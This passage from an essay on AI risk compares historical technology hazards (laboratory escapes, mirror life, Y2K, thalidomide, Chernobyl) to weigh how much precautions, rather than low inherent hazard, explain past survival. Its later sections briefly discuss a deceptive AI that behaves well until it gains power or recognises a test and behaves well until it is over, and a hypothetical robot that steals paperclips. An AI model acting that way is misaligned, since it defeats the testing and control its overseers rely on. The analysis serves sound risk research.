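Most accidents end without an outbreak. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* cites 639 reports of releases from American laboratories between 2004 and 2010. Eleven involved infections, and none led to a death or to anyone else catching the disease. In Canada, where reporting is mandatory, *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins* (Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024) reports 361 confirmed exposures from 2016 to 2022. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to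 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) reports nine incidents in which someone was infected or poisoned, so roughly 3 per cent of exposures caused illness. Most of those affected were experienced workers. Worldwide, *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* reports 309 incidents between 2000 and 2021, eight of them fatal, and attributes 69 per cent to procedural mistakes.

Containment only partly explains these modest figures. *Salmonella* and *E. coli* accounted for six of the nine Canadian incidents, and neither is likely to start a pandemic. Several of the germs that American laboratories must report, such as anthrax, hardly ever spread from person to person. In 2019 a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, used expired disinfectant on its waste gas, and more than 10,000 people in the area later tested positive for brucellosis, an infection normally caught from livestock.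 Despite this containment failure, there was no epidemic because brucellosis rarely spreads between people.

The true number of accidents is certainly higher than the number recorded. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* warns that every earlier list is incomplete, partly because laboratories report on themselves. A country with hundreds of recorded incidents may just be reporting more honestly than a country with none. *A Review of Laboratory-Acquired Infections in the Asia-Pacific* says many experts consider the risk of an escape low, especially where rules are strong and well enforced. That is compatible with the mitigation explanation, but it is no reason to think the risk is low where enforcement is weak.

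Two disputed cases matter more than all the others combined. The influenza virus that spread around the world in 1977 was almost identical to strains from about 1950, although flu viruses normally change every year. Most researchers conclude that someone had kept it in a freezer, but they disagree about whether it got out through a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial. Many virologists think the virus that causes COVID-19 passed to people from animals at a market in Wuhan, while others suspect a laboratory accident in the same city.

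If COVID-19 came from a laboratory, a containment failure killed some 15 million people in the pandemic's first two years alone. That is only about an eightieth of Bostrom's threshold for the devastation of civilisation. The low-hazard explanation may therefore be right that even work with contagious germs could not end civilisation, but it is clearly wrong about disasters on the scale of a pandemic.

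### Mirror life

Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. Living things build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. Mirror life would be an organism with all of these reversed. It does not exist, and experts quoted in Science Focus' *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* think it would take 10 to 30 years to make.

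CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* recounts how 38 scientists warned in *Science* in December 2024 that mirror bacteria might get past the defences of people, animals and crops, because immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules. The viruses and other microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not recognise mirror bacteria either. Some of the signatories had themselves been working towards mirror cells.

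David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, thinks the danger is overstated. He told Science Focus that short chains of mirror amino acids have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies, and that several common antibiotics should work on mirror cells. He expects mirror organisms to be less of a threat than drug-resistant germs. The immune evidence comes from these short chains, though, and nobody knows how an immune system would respond to a whole mirror bacterium.

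The case for restraint does not depend on settling this. Sebastian Oehm, who works on mirror proteins and helped write a later warning, points out that mirror bacteria would be dangerous and not very useful, and that the more useful mirror molecules are not very dangerous. The scientists at Asilomar had to postpone experiments they badly wanted to do. Giving up mirror bacteria is a much smaller sacrifice, because the medical benefits come from the molecules. It is harder to decide how early to stop. Some researchers want to build a mirror ribosome, the structure that assembles proteins in a cell, because it would make mirror drugs easier to produce. Others think it would remove one of the main obstacles to making a mirror cell.

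In February 2025, fifty years after the original conference, scientists met again at Asilomar. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, participants signed an appeal against creating mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee went further and recommended a global moratorium. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) called for an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments by scientists and funders.

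The first firm American rule came on 20 July 2026, when the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) ended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that make a biological agent more harmful in specified ways. A footnote adds the creation of mirror organisms. The policy does not restrict most purely computational work, and according to the policy, stopping privately funded research would take a new law. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who favour tighter regulation fear the vague wording will make the rules less clear.

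If these efforts succeed and nobody has built a mirror bacterium by 2060, there will have been no mirror-life disaster, whether such bacteria are deadly or harmless. The absence of a disaster would therefore not be evidence of how dangerous they are, or that restraint had worked, since mirror cells might have been too hard to make. Researchers learned that the hazard from recombinant DNA was low by doing the experiments under containment. They cannot safely do that with mirror bacteria, because the first failure might be irreversible. The evidence has to come from studying the bacteria's components instead. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, is offering grants to test how immune systems and antibiotics deal with mirror molecules, without making anything close to a living mirror cell.

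The essay *Mirror Life* argues against an outright ban on the grounds that, in earlier scares, "the disasters never arrived, but the benefits did". It proposes building safeguards and watching closely instead. This argument from past survival fits recombinant DNA quite well, but not smallpox in Birmingham or SARS in Beijing. Mirror life has no record of its own, so we can't tell which of these cases it resembles.

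### What should count as one technology?

American regulators are moving away from treating gene splicing as the hazard. Whether the NIH guidelines apply depends on the technique used, so for nearly fifty years they have covered altered genes but not natural pathogens, which have come under other rules. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), published in August, proposes a replacement that would cover natural germs that cause human disease, along with toxins and prions. A single member of a university's safety committee could approve some low-risk genetic work, while new or emerging agents without an established containment level would need approval from NIH itself. Institutions would also have to publish their accident reports. NIH planned to publish the final policy in autumn 2026, according to its slides (NIH, 2026).

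A list of technologies that civilisation has survived should make the same distinction, with routine gene splicing under low hazard and work with contagious germs under mitigation. That mitigation has not prevented some serious leaks, and perhaps one enormous one. Anyone who cites biotechnology as a precedent should say which kind of work they mean.

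## What happened where precautions were uneven?

The effect of safety rules is easier to see in a natural experiment, where people happened to handle the same technology carefully in some places and carelessly in others. Splicing genes and handling smallpox are such different kinds of work that comparing their records can't show how much the rules achieved. The year 2000 computer problem, the drug thalidomide and nuclear power stations each provide a natural experiment, though some are much cleaner than others.

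### The year 2000 computer problem

In the 1960s and 1970s computer storage was expensive, so programmers wrote years with two digits. A program that stored the year 2000 as "00" would read it as 1900. It might then reject a valid credit card or miscalculate someone's age. The payroll system of Berlin's German Opera treated a child born in 1995 as 95 years old. Programmers could repair such programs one by one. People also feared that chips with built-in clocks would stop power stations, lifts and hospital equipment all at once at midnight on 31 December 1999.

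Martyn Thomas, in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017), estimates that preparations cost $300 billion to $500 billion worldwide, but says the evidence for this is poor. He led a consultancy's international Y2K work, so he is not neutral. The UN-sponsored International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) compared countries' 1999 spending on preparation per telephone line, using lines as a rough proxy for the number of digital systems. Sweden spent $318 per line and Bulgaria $2. The table shows three other countries, with some of the failures listed in *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, which did not verify every report.

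| Country | Spending in 1999 | Per telephone line | Some reported failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $34 billion | about $195 | $50 million in Medicare payments arrived a day late; a spy-satellite ground station failed |
| Italy | $2.5 billion | $97 | Court computers failed in Naples and Venice; telephone billing errors |
| Venezuela | $100 million | $38 | A laboratory analyser and an aluminium plant's temperature monitor shut down |

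Effort also varied between sectors. The Inter-American Development Bank reported that large multinational banks had spent $200 million to $600 million each, while many small businesses and schools did almost nothing.

*The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005) describes how slowly most non-English-speaking countries responded. Italy's official coordinating body did not meet until February 1999. Many experts expected these countries to suffer as a result. The Christian Science Monitor's *A tech-linked world faces 'Y2K'* reported a forecast that critical systems would fail at half of Japan's companies, compared with 15 per cent of American ones. When a later report suggested that Italy and Spain were ready, an analyst told Computerworld that this was "ridiculous".

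No country suffered serious disruption, and the Cooperation Center found no significant difference in outcome between early and late starters. The rate of smaller failures may have differed. The Senate committee lists computer failures at about 5 per cent of private firms in Britain, which prepared heavily, and malfunctions at more than 15 per cent of small businesses in France. But the two figures cover different kinds of firm, and reporting was poor everywhere. Thirty-two governments reported no incidents, although news services had found many there.

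Heavy preparation did not prevent every harm either. The Independent's *Down's test anguish for 154 women after error* describes how hospital software in Sheffield miscalculated mothers' ages when estimating their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. The fault lasted from 4 January to 24 May 2000, according to The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening*, and staff found it only in a routine audit. Some precautions caused harm themselves. Martyn Thomas reports that a botched repair left the Pentagon unable to process any satellite intelligence for two and a half hours.

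Quiggin concludes that most of the money was wasted, including most of the A$12 billion that Australia is thought to have spent. He thinks people should have repaired only the few systems that had to run continuously and fixed the rest when they failed, as they do with other software bugs. In his view, the evidence for this was already available in 1999. Many organisations had started their 2000 financial year by then, and the consultancy Gartner expected about 35 per cent of all failures to occur during 1999. Since there were no reports of critical systems failing, his best estimate for critical failures in 2000 was zero, even without further repairs.

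That estimate was too confident. If the expected number of critical failures in 1999 had been three, there would still have been a 5 per cent chance of seeing none, and on Gartner's proportions five or six more would have followed in 2000. Still, Quiggin was closer to the truth than the people telling travellers to avoid Italy. He also explains the overspending well. Managers risked a lawsuit if they checked too little, particularly in English-speaking countries, but could credit the quiet New Year to their checking if they did too much.

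Defenders of the effort have several explanations for why countries that lagged in preparing did so well. John Koskinen, who coordinated the American preparations, said in an interview published by the Co-Intelligence Institute that poorer countries relied less on digital technology. Quiggin accepts this for very poor countries but calls it absurd for Italy, which had computers everywhere. He adds that countries with older machines should have had more trouble, because the fault was most common in old software.

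Countries that started late also benefited from repairs that others had paid for. Suppliers corrected products that they sold everywhere, and multinational companies fixed their foreign branches. Late starters could also do their own repairs for less. In 1996 it cost $1 to $2 to repair a line of business software, and forecasters expected the price to pass $4 by 1998, but automated tools reduced it to a few cents. A country's spending is therefore a poor measure of how well protected it was.

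Quiggin replies that borrowed fixes would not have helped if every device needed checking, and asks why Australia didn't wait and borrow them too. Australia probably could have, but somebody had to develop the tools and find out which devices were safe to ignore, so not every country could have waited as Italy did.

Quick repairs hid many of the year-2000 failures. On the night of the date change, power companies and other operators had extra staff on duty, ready to run equipment by hand. In earlier surveys, more than 70 per cent of American companies reported that they had already had such faults, almost none of which the public had noticed. Quiggin takes this as proof that fixing systems after they fail works. It did work for small businesses, but keeping engineers on duty in case of failures is also a precaution.

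Tests give the best evidence that some of the danger was real, because they don't depend on comparing countries. Martyn Thomas reports that when a Swedish power company set a reactor's computers forward to 1 January 2000, the computers shut the reactor down. Chrysler ran the same test at an assembly plant, and the security system locked everyone in. The US Coast Guard found errors that would have made ships lose their steering.

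Tests also showed that serious faults were rare in ordinary equipment. The food company Kraft examined 832 industrial controllers and found that about 83 used dates. Three of those, or 4 per cent, had a fault. In late 1998 forecasters expected 2 to 3 per cent of embedded chips to fail, but by the end of 1999 tests suggested that only 0.001 per cent would, according to the Senate committee.

The year 2000 problem therefore affected large systems and embedded chips differently. Large systems that calculated with dates, such as payrolls and bank records, would have gone wrong in great numbers, and repairing them beforehand was mostly worth the cost. Most embedded chips were harmless, and people wasted a great deal of money checking devices such as fax machines and microwave ovens. Twenty-five years on, Quiggin agrees in *Y2K* that critical systems needed fixing, but he expects the wider argument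 never to end. Governments are partly to blame because they never seriously evaluated the work they had paid for.

### Thalidomide

The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and many women took it for morning sickness. *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* reports that companies marketed it in 46 countries and advertised it as completely safe until November 1961. But taking it even briefly in early pregnancy can stop a baby's arms and legs from forming properly and damage the eyes, ears and internal organs.

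West Germany had no effective drug law, and its pharmacies sold thalidomide without a prescription. The drug harmed some 5,000 West German children and at least 10,000 worldwide, according to *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany*, and many more died in the womb.

In the United States, a company had to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe before selling it. Global Health NOW describes how Frances Kelsey, the official who reviewed thalidomide, distrusted the manufacturer's safety data and kept asking for more. She worried at first about thin evidence and later about reports of nerve damage in adults. When she first raised doubts, nobody had linked the drug to birth defects. The rule worked against a danger its drafters had not foreseen, because the company had to prove safety and the government did not have to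 prove harm.

Thalidomide still reached some Americans. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* reports that the manufacturer gave more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors for what it called clinical trials. The doctors gave them to about 20,000 patients. At least 207 of these patients were pregnant, and 17 later reported having deformed infants.

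That count is probably too low. According to the survivors' account *The True Story of Thalidomide in the US*, the FDA at first wrongly said that no woman in the trials had given birth to an affected baby. The New York Times' *Thalidomide Use Did Happen Here, These Americans Say* (2020) describes people still seeking recognition. Even so, the United States had far fewer cases than West Germany. It had more than four times as many births in these years, so at the West German rate about 22,000 American children would have been affected. That estimate is too high, because West Germans took a lot of medicines and could buy this one over the counter, but even a tenth of it would be more than a hundred times the 17 reported cases.

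The trial tablets also make the comparison more convincing, because they show that the hazard was the same in both countries. About 8 per cent of the pregnant women known to have taken them reported a deformed baby, and many of the others would have taken them too late in pregnancy to do this kind of damage. So the difference in cases did not arise because American women were less vulnerable or German doctors were better at spotting deformities. East Germany, whose people differed little from West Germans except in their government, also refused to license the drug and had very few cases.

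Evidence for mitigation is rarely clearer than this, but the protection was weaker than it looks. American law gave Kelsey only sixty days at a time to object, so she had to keep finding the application incomplete. Helen Taussig, a doctor who alerted Americans to the deformities, was convinced that the system would have let the drug through. News of the deformities in Europe ended the company's bid for approval before it could wear the FDA down.

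Thalidomide is also famous because the FDA's refusal to approve it turned out well. To judge the FDA's caution as a whole, we would have to count the useful drugs it delayed and the patients who died waiting for them. This case shows only that the FDA was right to withhold thalidomide, which left Americans with one fewer sedative.

### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The reactor had shut itself down within seconds, but its fuel kept producing heat. Operators misread their instruments and reduced the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The reactor stood inside a containment building of thick, steel-lined concrete, designed to hold in whatever escaped. The building withstood a hydrogen burn inside it that afternoon.

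On 26 April 1986, operators at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine were running a low-power test with some safety systems switched off. The reactor's power surged out of control within seconds, and explosions blew off its lid, which weighed over a thousand tonnes. Strong concrete chambers enclosed some of the pipework, but the reactor had only an ordinary industrial roof above it. The core was exposed to the air and burned for about ten days.

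Three Mile Island released about 15 of the more than 60 million curies of radioactive iodine in its core, while Chernobyl released almost 50 million curies. Radioactive iodine collects in the thyroid gland and causes cancer, especially in children. The two million people living nearest to Three Mile Island received less radiation on average than a chest X-ray gives, and later studies have found no clear rise in cancer. At Chernobyl, about thirty people died within months. By 2005, doctors had diagnosed more than 6,000 thyroid cancers in people exposed as children or teenagers, many caused by contaminated milk. A report by UN agencies projected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the most exposed, and other estimates are much higher.

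The containment building does not explain all of this difference, because the two reactors also behaved differently. The American reactor used water both to cool the fuel and to sustain the chain reaction, so losing the water stopped the reaction. The Soviet reactor used graphite to sustain the reaction, and at low power the reaction sped up as the cooling water boiled away. The graphite then caught fire, and the fire carried radioactive material high into the air. Three Mile Island's building had to withstand hot gas and a hydrogen burn, but it probably would not have survived the explosions at Chernobyl. Much of the iodine at Three Mile Island also dissolved in water before it could reach the open air.

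The third case is Fukushima, where a tsunami cut off the power in 2011. Three reactors of American design melted down, and their smaller containments leaked. They released perhaps 6 to 28 per cent as much radioactive iodine as Chernobyl. Containment seems to help a good deal even when it fails, but nobody can reliably estimate how much, because there have been so few accidents and each was unlike the others.

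The comparison is a fairer test of everything the two countries did about safety. Soviet planners chose a reactor that was cheap to build from standard parts, and they knew from an accident near Leningrad in 1975 that it could be unstable. They could have picked another design, as they did for many of their other stations. If choosing a safer reactor counts as mitigation, mitigation explains most of the gap. After 1986, Soviet engineers changed the fuel and control rods in the remaining reactors of that type, and several of these ran for decades without another such accident.

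### Dangers with no comparison group

American caution over thalidomide in 1962 spared thousands of children, while much of the caution over computer chips in 2000 achieved nothing. Only the results from West Germany and Italy reveal this difference, because the two episodes looked much the same in the United States. Each time, experts had warned of a danger, officials had insisted on caution, and very little had happened.

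These comparisons work only when harm stays roughly where people were careless. Thalidomide meets this condition well, because a tablet swallowed in Hamburg could not harm a baby in Ohio. With computers, protection spread from countries that paid for repairs to countries that did not. Chernobyl's fallout reached Sweden, where a worker set off a radiation alarm at a power station, giving the first warning outside the Soviet Union. If the fallout had been as bad in Sweden as in Ukraine, a study comparing the two countries' health records would have found no benefit from Swedish reactor safety.

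When a danger is fully global, every country gets the same outcome, however careful it was. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten countries work on something that could cause a worldwide disaster. Nine are careful and each has a 0.1 per cent chance a year of causing it, while the tenth is careless and has a 5 per cent chance. The world then faces a risk of nearly 6 per cent a year, most of it from the careless country. Each year either all ten are unharmed or all ten are ruined, so comparing their losses would not reveal which had good safety rules.

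These cases were also informative because the harm was repeated. Doctors recognised what thalidomide did because the same rare deformities kept appearing in different towns. Americans could also learn from harm done to people elsewhere. Had every country approved thalidomide on the same day, there would have been no foreign cases to warn Kelsey's superiors before American women began taking it. If the first disaster is worldwide and final, nobody will have earlier cases to learn from.

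Engineers did get around this for the year 2000 problem, which was also worldwide and had only one date, by moving clocks forward and watching what broke. This test worked because they knew exactly what would trigger the fault, could reproduce it on a machine they had taken out of service, and could set the clock back afterwards.

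## How does each explanation change the estimate of AI risk?

People estimating AI risk can't compare careful countries with careless ones when the danger would strike everywhere at once, so they rely on the record of other technologies. What that record implies for AI depends on why civilisation survived those technologies.

### Projecting the past onto AI

Suppose AI's intrinsic hazard matches that of the twenty technologies in the earlier example. It is then 1 per cent if the low-hazard explanation is right and 10 per cent if the mitigation explanation is right. As before, the residual risk is r = h(1 − m):

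| Explanation of the past | AI with no mitigation | AI with 50% prevented | AI with 90% prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low hazard (h = 1%) | 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Mitigation (h = 10%) | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| Equal confidence in each | 5.5% | 2.75% | 0.55% |

These figures are illustrations, and they assume that AI resembles the past cases.

Someone who argues from past survival expects AI to carry a risk of about 1 per cent, like earlier technologies. If the low-hazard explanation is right, the risk is that low even without precautions, whereas under the mitigation explanation it is that low only if people again prevent 90 per cent of the hazard. Both explanations predict the same survival record, so we can't use the record to tell which one applies to AI.

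Raising mitigation from 50 to 90 per cent lowers the risk by 0.4 percentage points if the low-hazard explanation is right and by 4 points if the mitigation explanation is right. For a catastrophe that just meets Bostrom's threshold of 1.2 billion deaths, this would save 4.8 million lives on average in the first case and 48 million in the second. Precautions are therefore worth a tenth as much under the low-hazard explanation, but inexpensive ones would still be well worth taking.

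Even a small doubt about low hazard can also have a large effect on the risk estimate. A person who is 90 per cent confident in low hazard and gives mitigation the other 10 per cent should put the risk without precautions at 1.9 per cent. More than half of that figure comes from the possibility that mitigation is the correct explanation.

The luck explanation belongs with the mitigation row because the hazard is 10 per cent in both. But it gives less reason to expect good containment, because if luck saved us, people never contained the earlier dangers well.

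If AI does not resemble the past cases, its hazard could be far outside this range. Pinker (2026), who has doubted AI extinction scenarios since 2018, notes in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* that the blogger Scott Alexander puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, expect extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods. If the hazard were 50 per cent, preventing 90 per cent of it would leave a risk of 5 per cent, and reducing the risk to 1 per cent would require preventing 98 per cent of the hazard.

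### Past false alarms

The best-known argument for low hazard is based on earlier scares. Wladawsky-Berger (2023) quotes Andreessen's claim that every important new technology, "from electric lighting to automobiles to radio to the Internet", set off a moral panic. But Andreessen concedes in *Why AI will save the world* (2023) that many new technologies have led to bad outcomes.

Yann LeCun, then at Meta, made a similar argument at a debate in Toronto in June 2023, where he and Melanie Mitchell opposed the motion that AI research poses an existential threat, while Max Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio supported it (Munk Debates, *Munk Dialogue on AI*, 2023). LeCun said that Socrates opposed writing, that the Catholic Church opposed the printing press, and that people once thought train passengers could not breathe at 50 kilometres an hour. When Bengio said that AI was unprecedented because it could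 design improved copies of itself, LeCun replied that people had said the same about computers fifty years earlier.

Lists of past technologies whose dangers people overestimated don't show that people usually overestimate the dangers of new technologies, or that they are probably doing so with AI, because the lists include only technologies that proved safe. They leave out airships, for example, because people who warned against using them for mass transport were right. Applying the lists to AI therefore assumes that AI will turn out to be safe too.

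A fair test would start with past warnings and count how many came true. In 1974, chemists warned about CFCs and biologists warned about gene splicing. The chemists were right, while the biologists' fears proved almost groundless. Both groups were experts who gave their reasons, so they are better precedents for today's warnings than the people who were afraid of trains.

This objection works better against claims about harm in general than against claims about the end of civilisation. No technology has ended civilisation, and that fact doesn't depend on which examples we pick, though containment may be the reason for it.

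Defenders of the argument can reply that most technologies were not safe at first. There are many more bad ways than good ways to build an engine, and fires destroyed vehicles of every kind before engineers added firewalls and extinguishers. This is a better account of trains and cars than the claim that they were always harmless. But this reply replaces the low-hazard explanation with adaptive mitigation, so it reassures us about AI only if people can correct AI in the same way.

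LeCun's fuller argument also depends on mitigation. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. LeCun's main premise on the podcast was that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough. He expects personal AI assistants to block manipulative AI systems much as spam filters block junk mail. He also expects breakthroughs to spread too fast for anyone to keep a decisive lead.

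### The conditions that helped before

People contained some earlier dangers well because they had early warning, agreement on how the harm occurred, substitutes, few producers, time to act and the ability to recover from mistakes. All six conditions applied to CFCs. Governments dealing with nuclear weapons had few producers to watch, but no substitute that would deter an enemy as well.

Of the explanations for why past technologies did not destroy us, early warning applies best to AI. *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk now back calls to slow AI down, though perhaps for selfish reasons. *The AI Existential Risk Essays, US vs China* (Parekh, 2026) finds that leaders of American laboratories have published a series of such warnings since 2024, but their Chinese counterparts have not.

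A warning helps only if someone acts on it. *The Clause That Can't Fire* (Herbst, 2026) cites an Axios report that senior AI executives privately expect a large-scale event, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. They reportedly think no regulation can pass before it, and want to shape the rules that follow. OpenAI said its exercises cover a range of scenarios and that it treats none as inevitable. If the executives are right, most AI regulation will be adaptive, passed after such an event.

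AI risk has no agreed mechanism of harm comparable to the chemistry by which chlorine destroys ozone. Koçak and colleagues compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions that podcast guests had drawn about existential risk, and found that 82 per cent of the pairs were contradictory. The guests mostly disagreed about causes and forecasts, and seldom about present facts. They are not a representative sample of experts, but their disagreement is enough to hinder a treaty, because negotiators need to know what to restrict.

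There may also be several ways AI could destroy us. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes misaligned systems, human misuse, failures within organisations and competition that leads to unsafe deployment. A rule that stops terrorists from using a model would not stop the model from pursuing the wrong goal when its own developer uses it.

Substitutes are scarce because the general ability that makes AI valuable also makes it dangerous. A refrigerator cools just as well with a different gas, but an AI system that cannot plan or write software is much less useful. Narrow systems could replace general ones for some tasks, such as reading medical scans, but no safer product works as well for most of what companies want from AI agents.

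Few developers can train the largest AI models, because training takes specialised chips that are scarce and very hard to make. Governments could track these chips somewhat as inspectors track plutonium. But once a developer publishes a trained model, anyone can copy it, and rivals catch up quickly. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. Controls on chips might therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability but not prevent it.

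It is less clear how much time governments have to respond to AI. Thirteen years passed between the first calculation that CFCs could damage the ozone layer and the Montreal Protocol. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) summarises the view that AI systems will automate most AI research within a few years and that this will quickly lead to superintelligence. If that view is right, governments may have less time to respond to AI than they took to respond to CFCs.

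Sienicki and Sienicki express the problem as a gap between capability and control:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

C_AI stands for what AI systems can do at a given time, and C_control for people's capacity to understand, monitor and stop them. The gap widens whenever capability grows faster than control. The formula is only shorthand, because the two have no common scale and a widening gap can still leave a margin of safety. But it does show why safeguards that improve every year may not be enough if capability grows faster.

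Most mistakes with AI have been recoverable so far, which favours adaptation. People disagree about whether this will remain true as systems become more capable.

In 2026, there is plenty of early warning about AI and few producers make its most advanced chips, but there is no agreed mechanism and there are no good substitutes. People still dispute whether there is enough time and whether future mistakes will be recoverable. Anyone who expects people to contain 90 per cent of AI's hazard, as in the mitigation example, therefore needs to explain how they will do it under worse conditions.

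### Adapting to AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most developed case that adaptation will work in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue, in effect, that people will have enough time to adapt and will be able to recover from mistakes. In a slide presentation of the same name, Narayanan says that AI will transform society over decades and that preparation for catastrophic risks is "on track", though work remains.

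Narayanan and Kapoor think companies will find most dangerous flaws early, because a system has to work reliably on small tasks before anyone trusts it with large ones. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it stole them, its makers would shut it down and redesign it. It would never get the chance to run a factory, let alone take over the world's resources. A deceptive system might behave well until it had gained power, but they regard deception as an engineering problem. They point out that developers already test for it, can examine a model's internal workings, and can use AI to help detect it.

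"AI as Normal Technology" argues that the main defences against misuse should be outside the model. A criminal can ask an AI system for a persuasive email without revealing that it is part of a fraud, so the system can't reliably refuse. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training work whether a person or an AI wrote the message. The paper also favours screening purchases of materials needed to make biological weapons. Defenders can also use AI to find weaknesses in their own software before attackers do.

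"AI as Normal Technology" therefore recommends resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from surprises. It rejects nonproliferation, the attempt to keep powerful AI in a few hands, because doing so concentrates power and makes everyone depend on a few companies. The paper acknowledges that the choice is hard, because making powerful models widely available helps defenders if AI is a normal technology but could release an uncontrollable system if it is not. More transparency would help in either case.

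In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published a year and a half later, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take rapid progress more seriously. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and want to measure whether AI is starting to automate AI research. They still think people and organisations will change more slowly than the technology, and that this will limit the pace of its effects. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so aligning them can be only one of several defences. They say resilience is the most neglected defence and "must become central".

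Much of this programme is worthwhile whichever explanation is right. A hospital that can keep working for a week without computers is safer from criminals, careless engineers and rogue AI systems. The claim that early testing will catch the worst problems is weaker. Testing works for a clumsy system, but a system that could recognise a test and behave well until it was over would pass.

Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with nuclear power has a similar gap. They argue that countries have little reason to neglect accident safety in a race, because each would suffer most of the harm from its own accidents, as with nuclear reactors. But Chernobyl's fallout crossed much of Europe, and software spreads more easily than fallout. *AI is not normal technology* also argues that gradual early effects don't show that AI is continuous with past technologies, because those effects may not stay gradual.

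According to Koçak and colleagues, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy objects on more basic grounds that people can recover from a cybersecurity failure but not from an existential one. He compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, and to writing the most complex software ever made without a single bug and keeping it bug-free for a century or more, even as it modifies itself.

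Yampolskiy asks too much by wanting a guarantee, since no dangerous technology comes with one and a very low risk could be acceptable. But he is right about second chances, because people can adapt only to failures they survive. Koçak and colleagues compared Yampolskiy with LeCun and found that both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current technology. The two men's dispute is about how fast capabilities will grow and whether people can recover from failures.

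Narayanan and Kapoor also call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true probability might be zero and that research could settle the question. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 astronomers thought had about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements resolved the uncertainty. A speculative risk can still be large enough to act on. Someone who sees an 80 per cent chance that the risk from AI is zero, and a 20 per cent chance that it is 25 per cent, would estimate it at 5 per cent until the research is done. Some questions about very capable AI may also be hard to answer without building it, whereas astronomers could study YR4 without making an impact more likely.

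### How much experts expect mitigation to achieve

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent attempt to quantify AI mitigation. It surveyed 272 experts in 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

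For each of 24 risks, experts in that area divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. They did this once assuming no additional AI-specific measures, and once assuming that governments and organisations make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts.

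Under business as usual, they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. With pragmatic mitigation, five risks stayed above 10 per cent and all 24 were at 5 per cent or more. The largest reductions included these:

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigation | Share of risk prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 22% | 12% | about 45% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | about 43% |
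| Competitive dynamics | 17% | 7% | about 59% |
| AI misalignment | 17% | 9% | about 47% |

The experts' answers imply that realistic new measures would reduce the risk from misalignment by 8 percentage points, from 17 per cent under business as usual. That is a reduction of roughly half, well short of 90 per cent. But the 17 per cent already reflects existing precautions. The risk without any precautions would be higher, and existing and new precautions together would prevent more than half of it.

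The percentages are not comparable with the projection for a civilisation-ending disaster. A million deaths is less than a thousandth of Bostrom's threshold, and a financial loss with no deaths could also qualify. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments using a threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030. Adding up the 24 risks would also be wrong, because one event could count under several of them.

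The experts may well have overestimated the risks. They specialise in AI risk, many volunteered for the survey, and earlier research found that such specialists give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with good forecasting records do. The estimated benefit of mitigation is somewhat less vulnerable to this bias, since an expert who doubles their risk estimates both with and without mitigation still gets the same percentage reduction. But Saeri and colleagues did not ask which measures would work, and they described pragmatic mitigation in one sentence, so each expert may have imagined different policies. The survey shows that informed people expect mitigation to help a good deal, but it does not test whether they are right.

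### Four routes to survival

Three philosophers approach the question from the other end, by asking how humanity could survive AI. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four routes:

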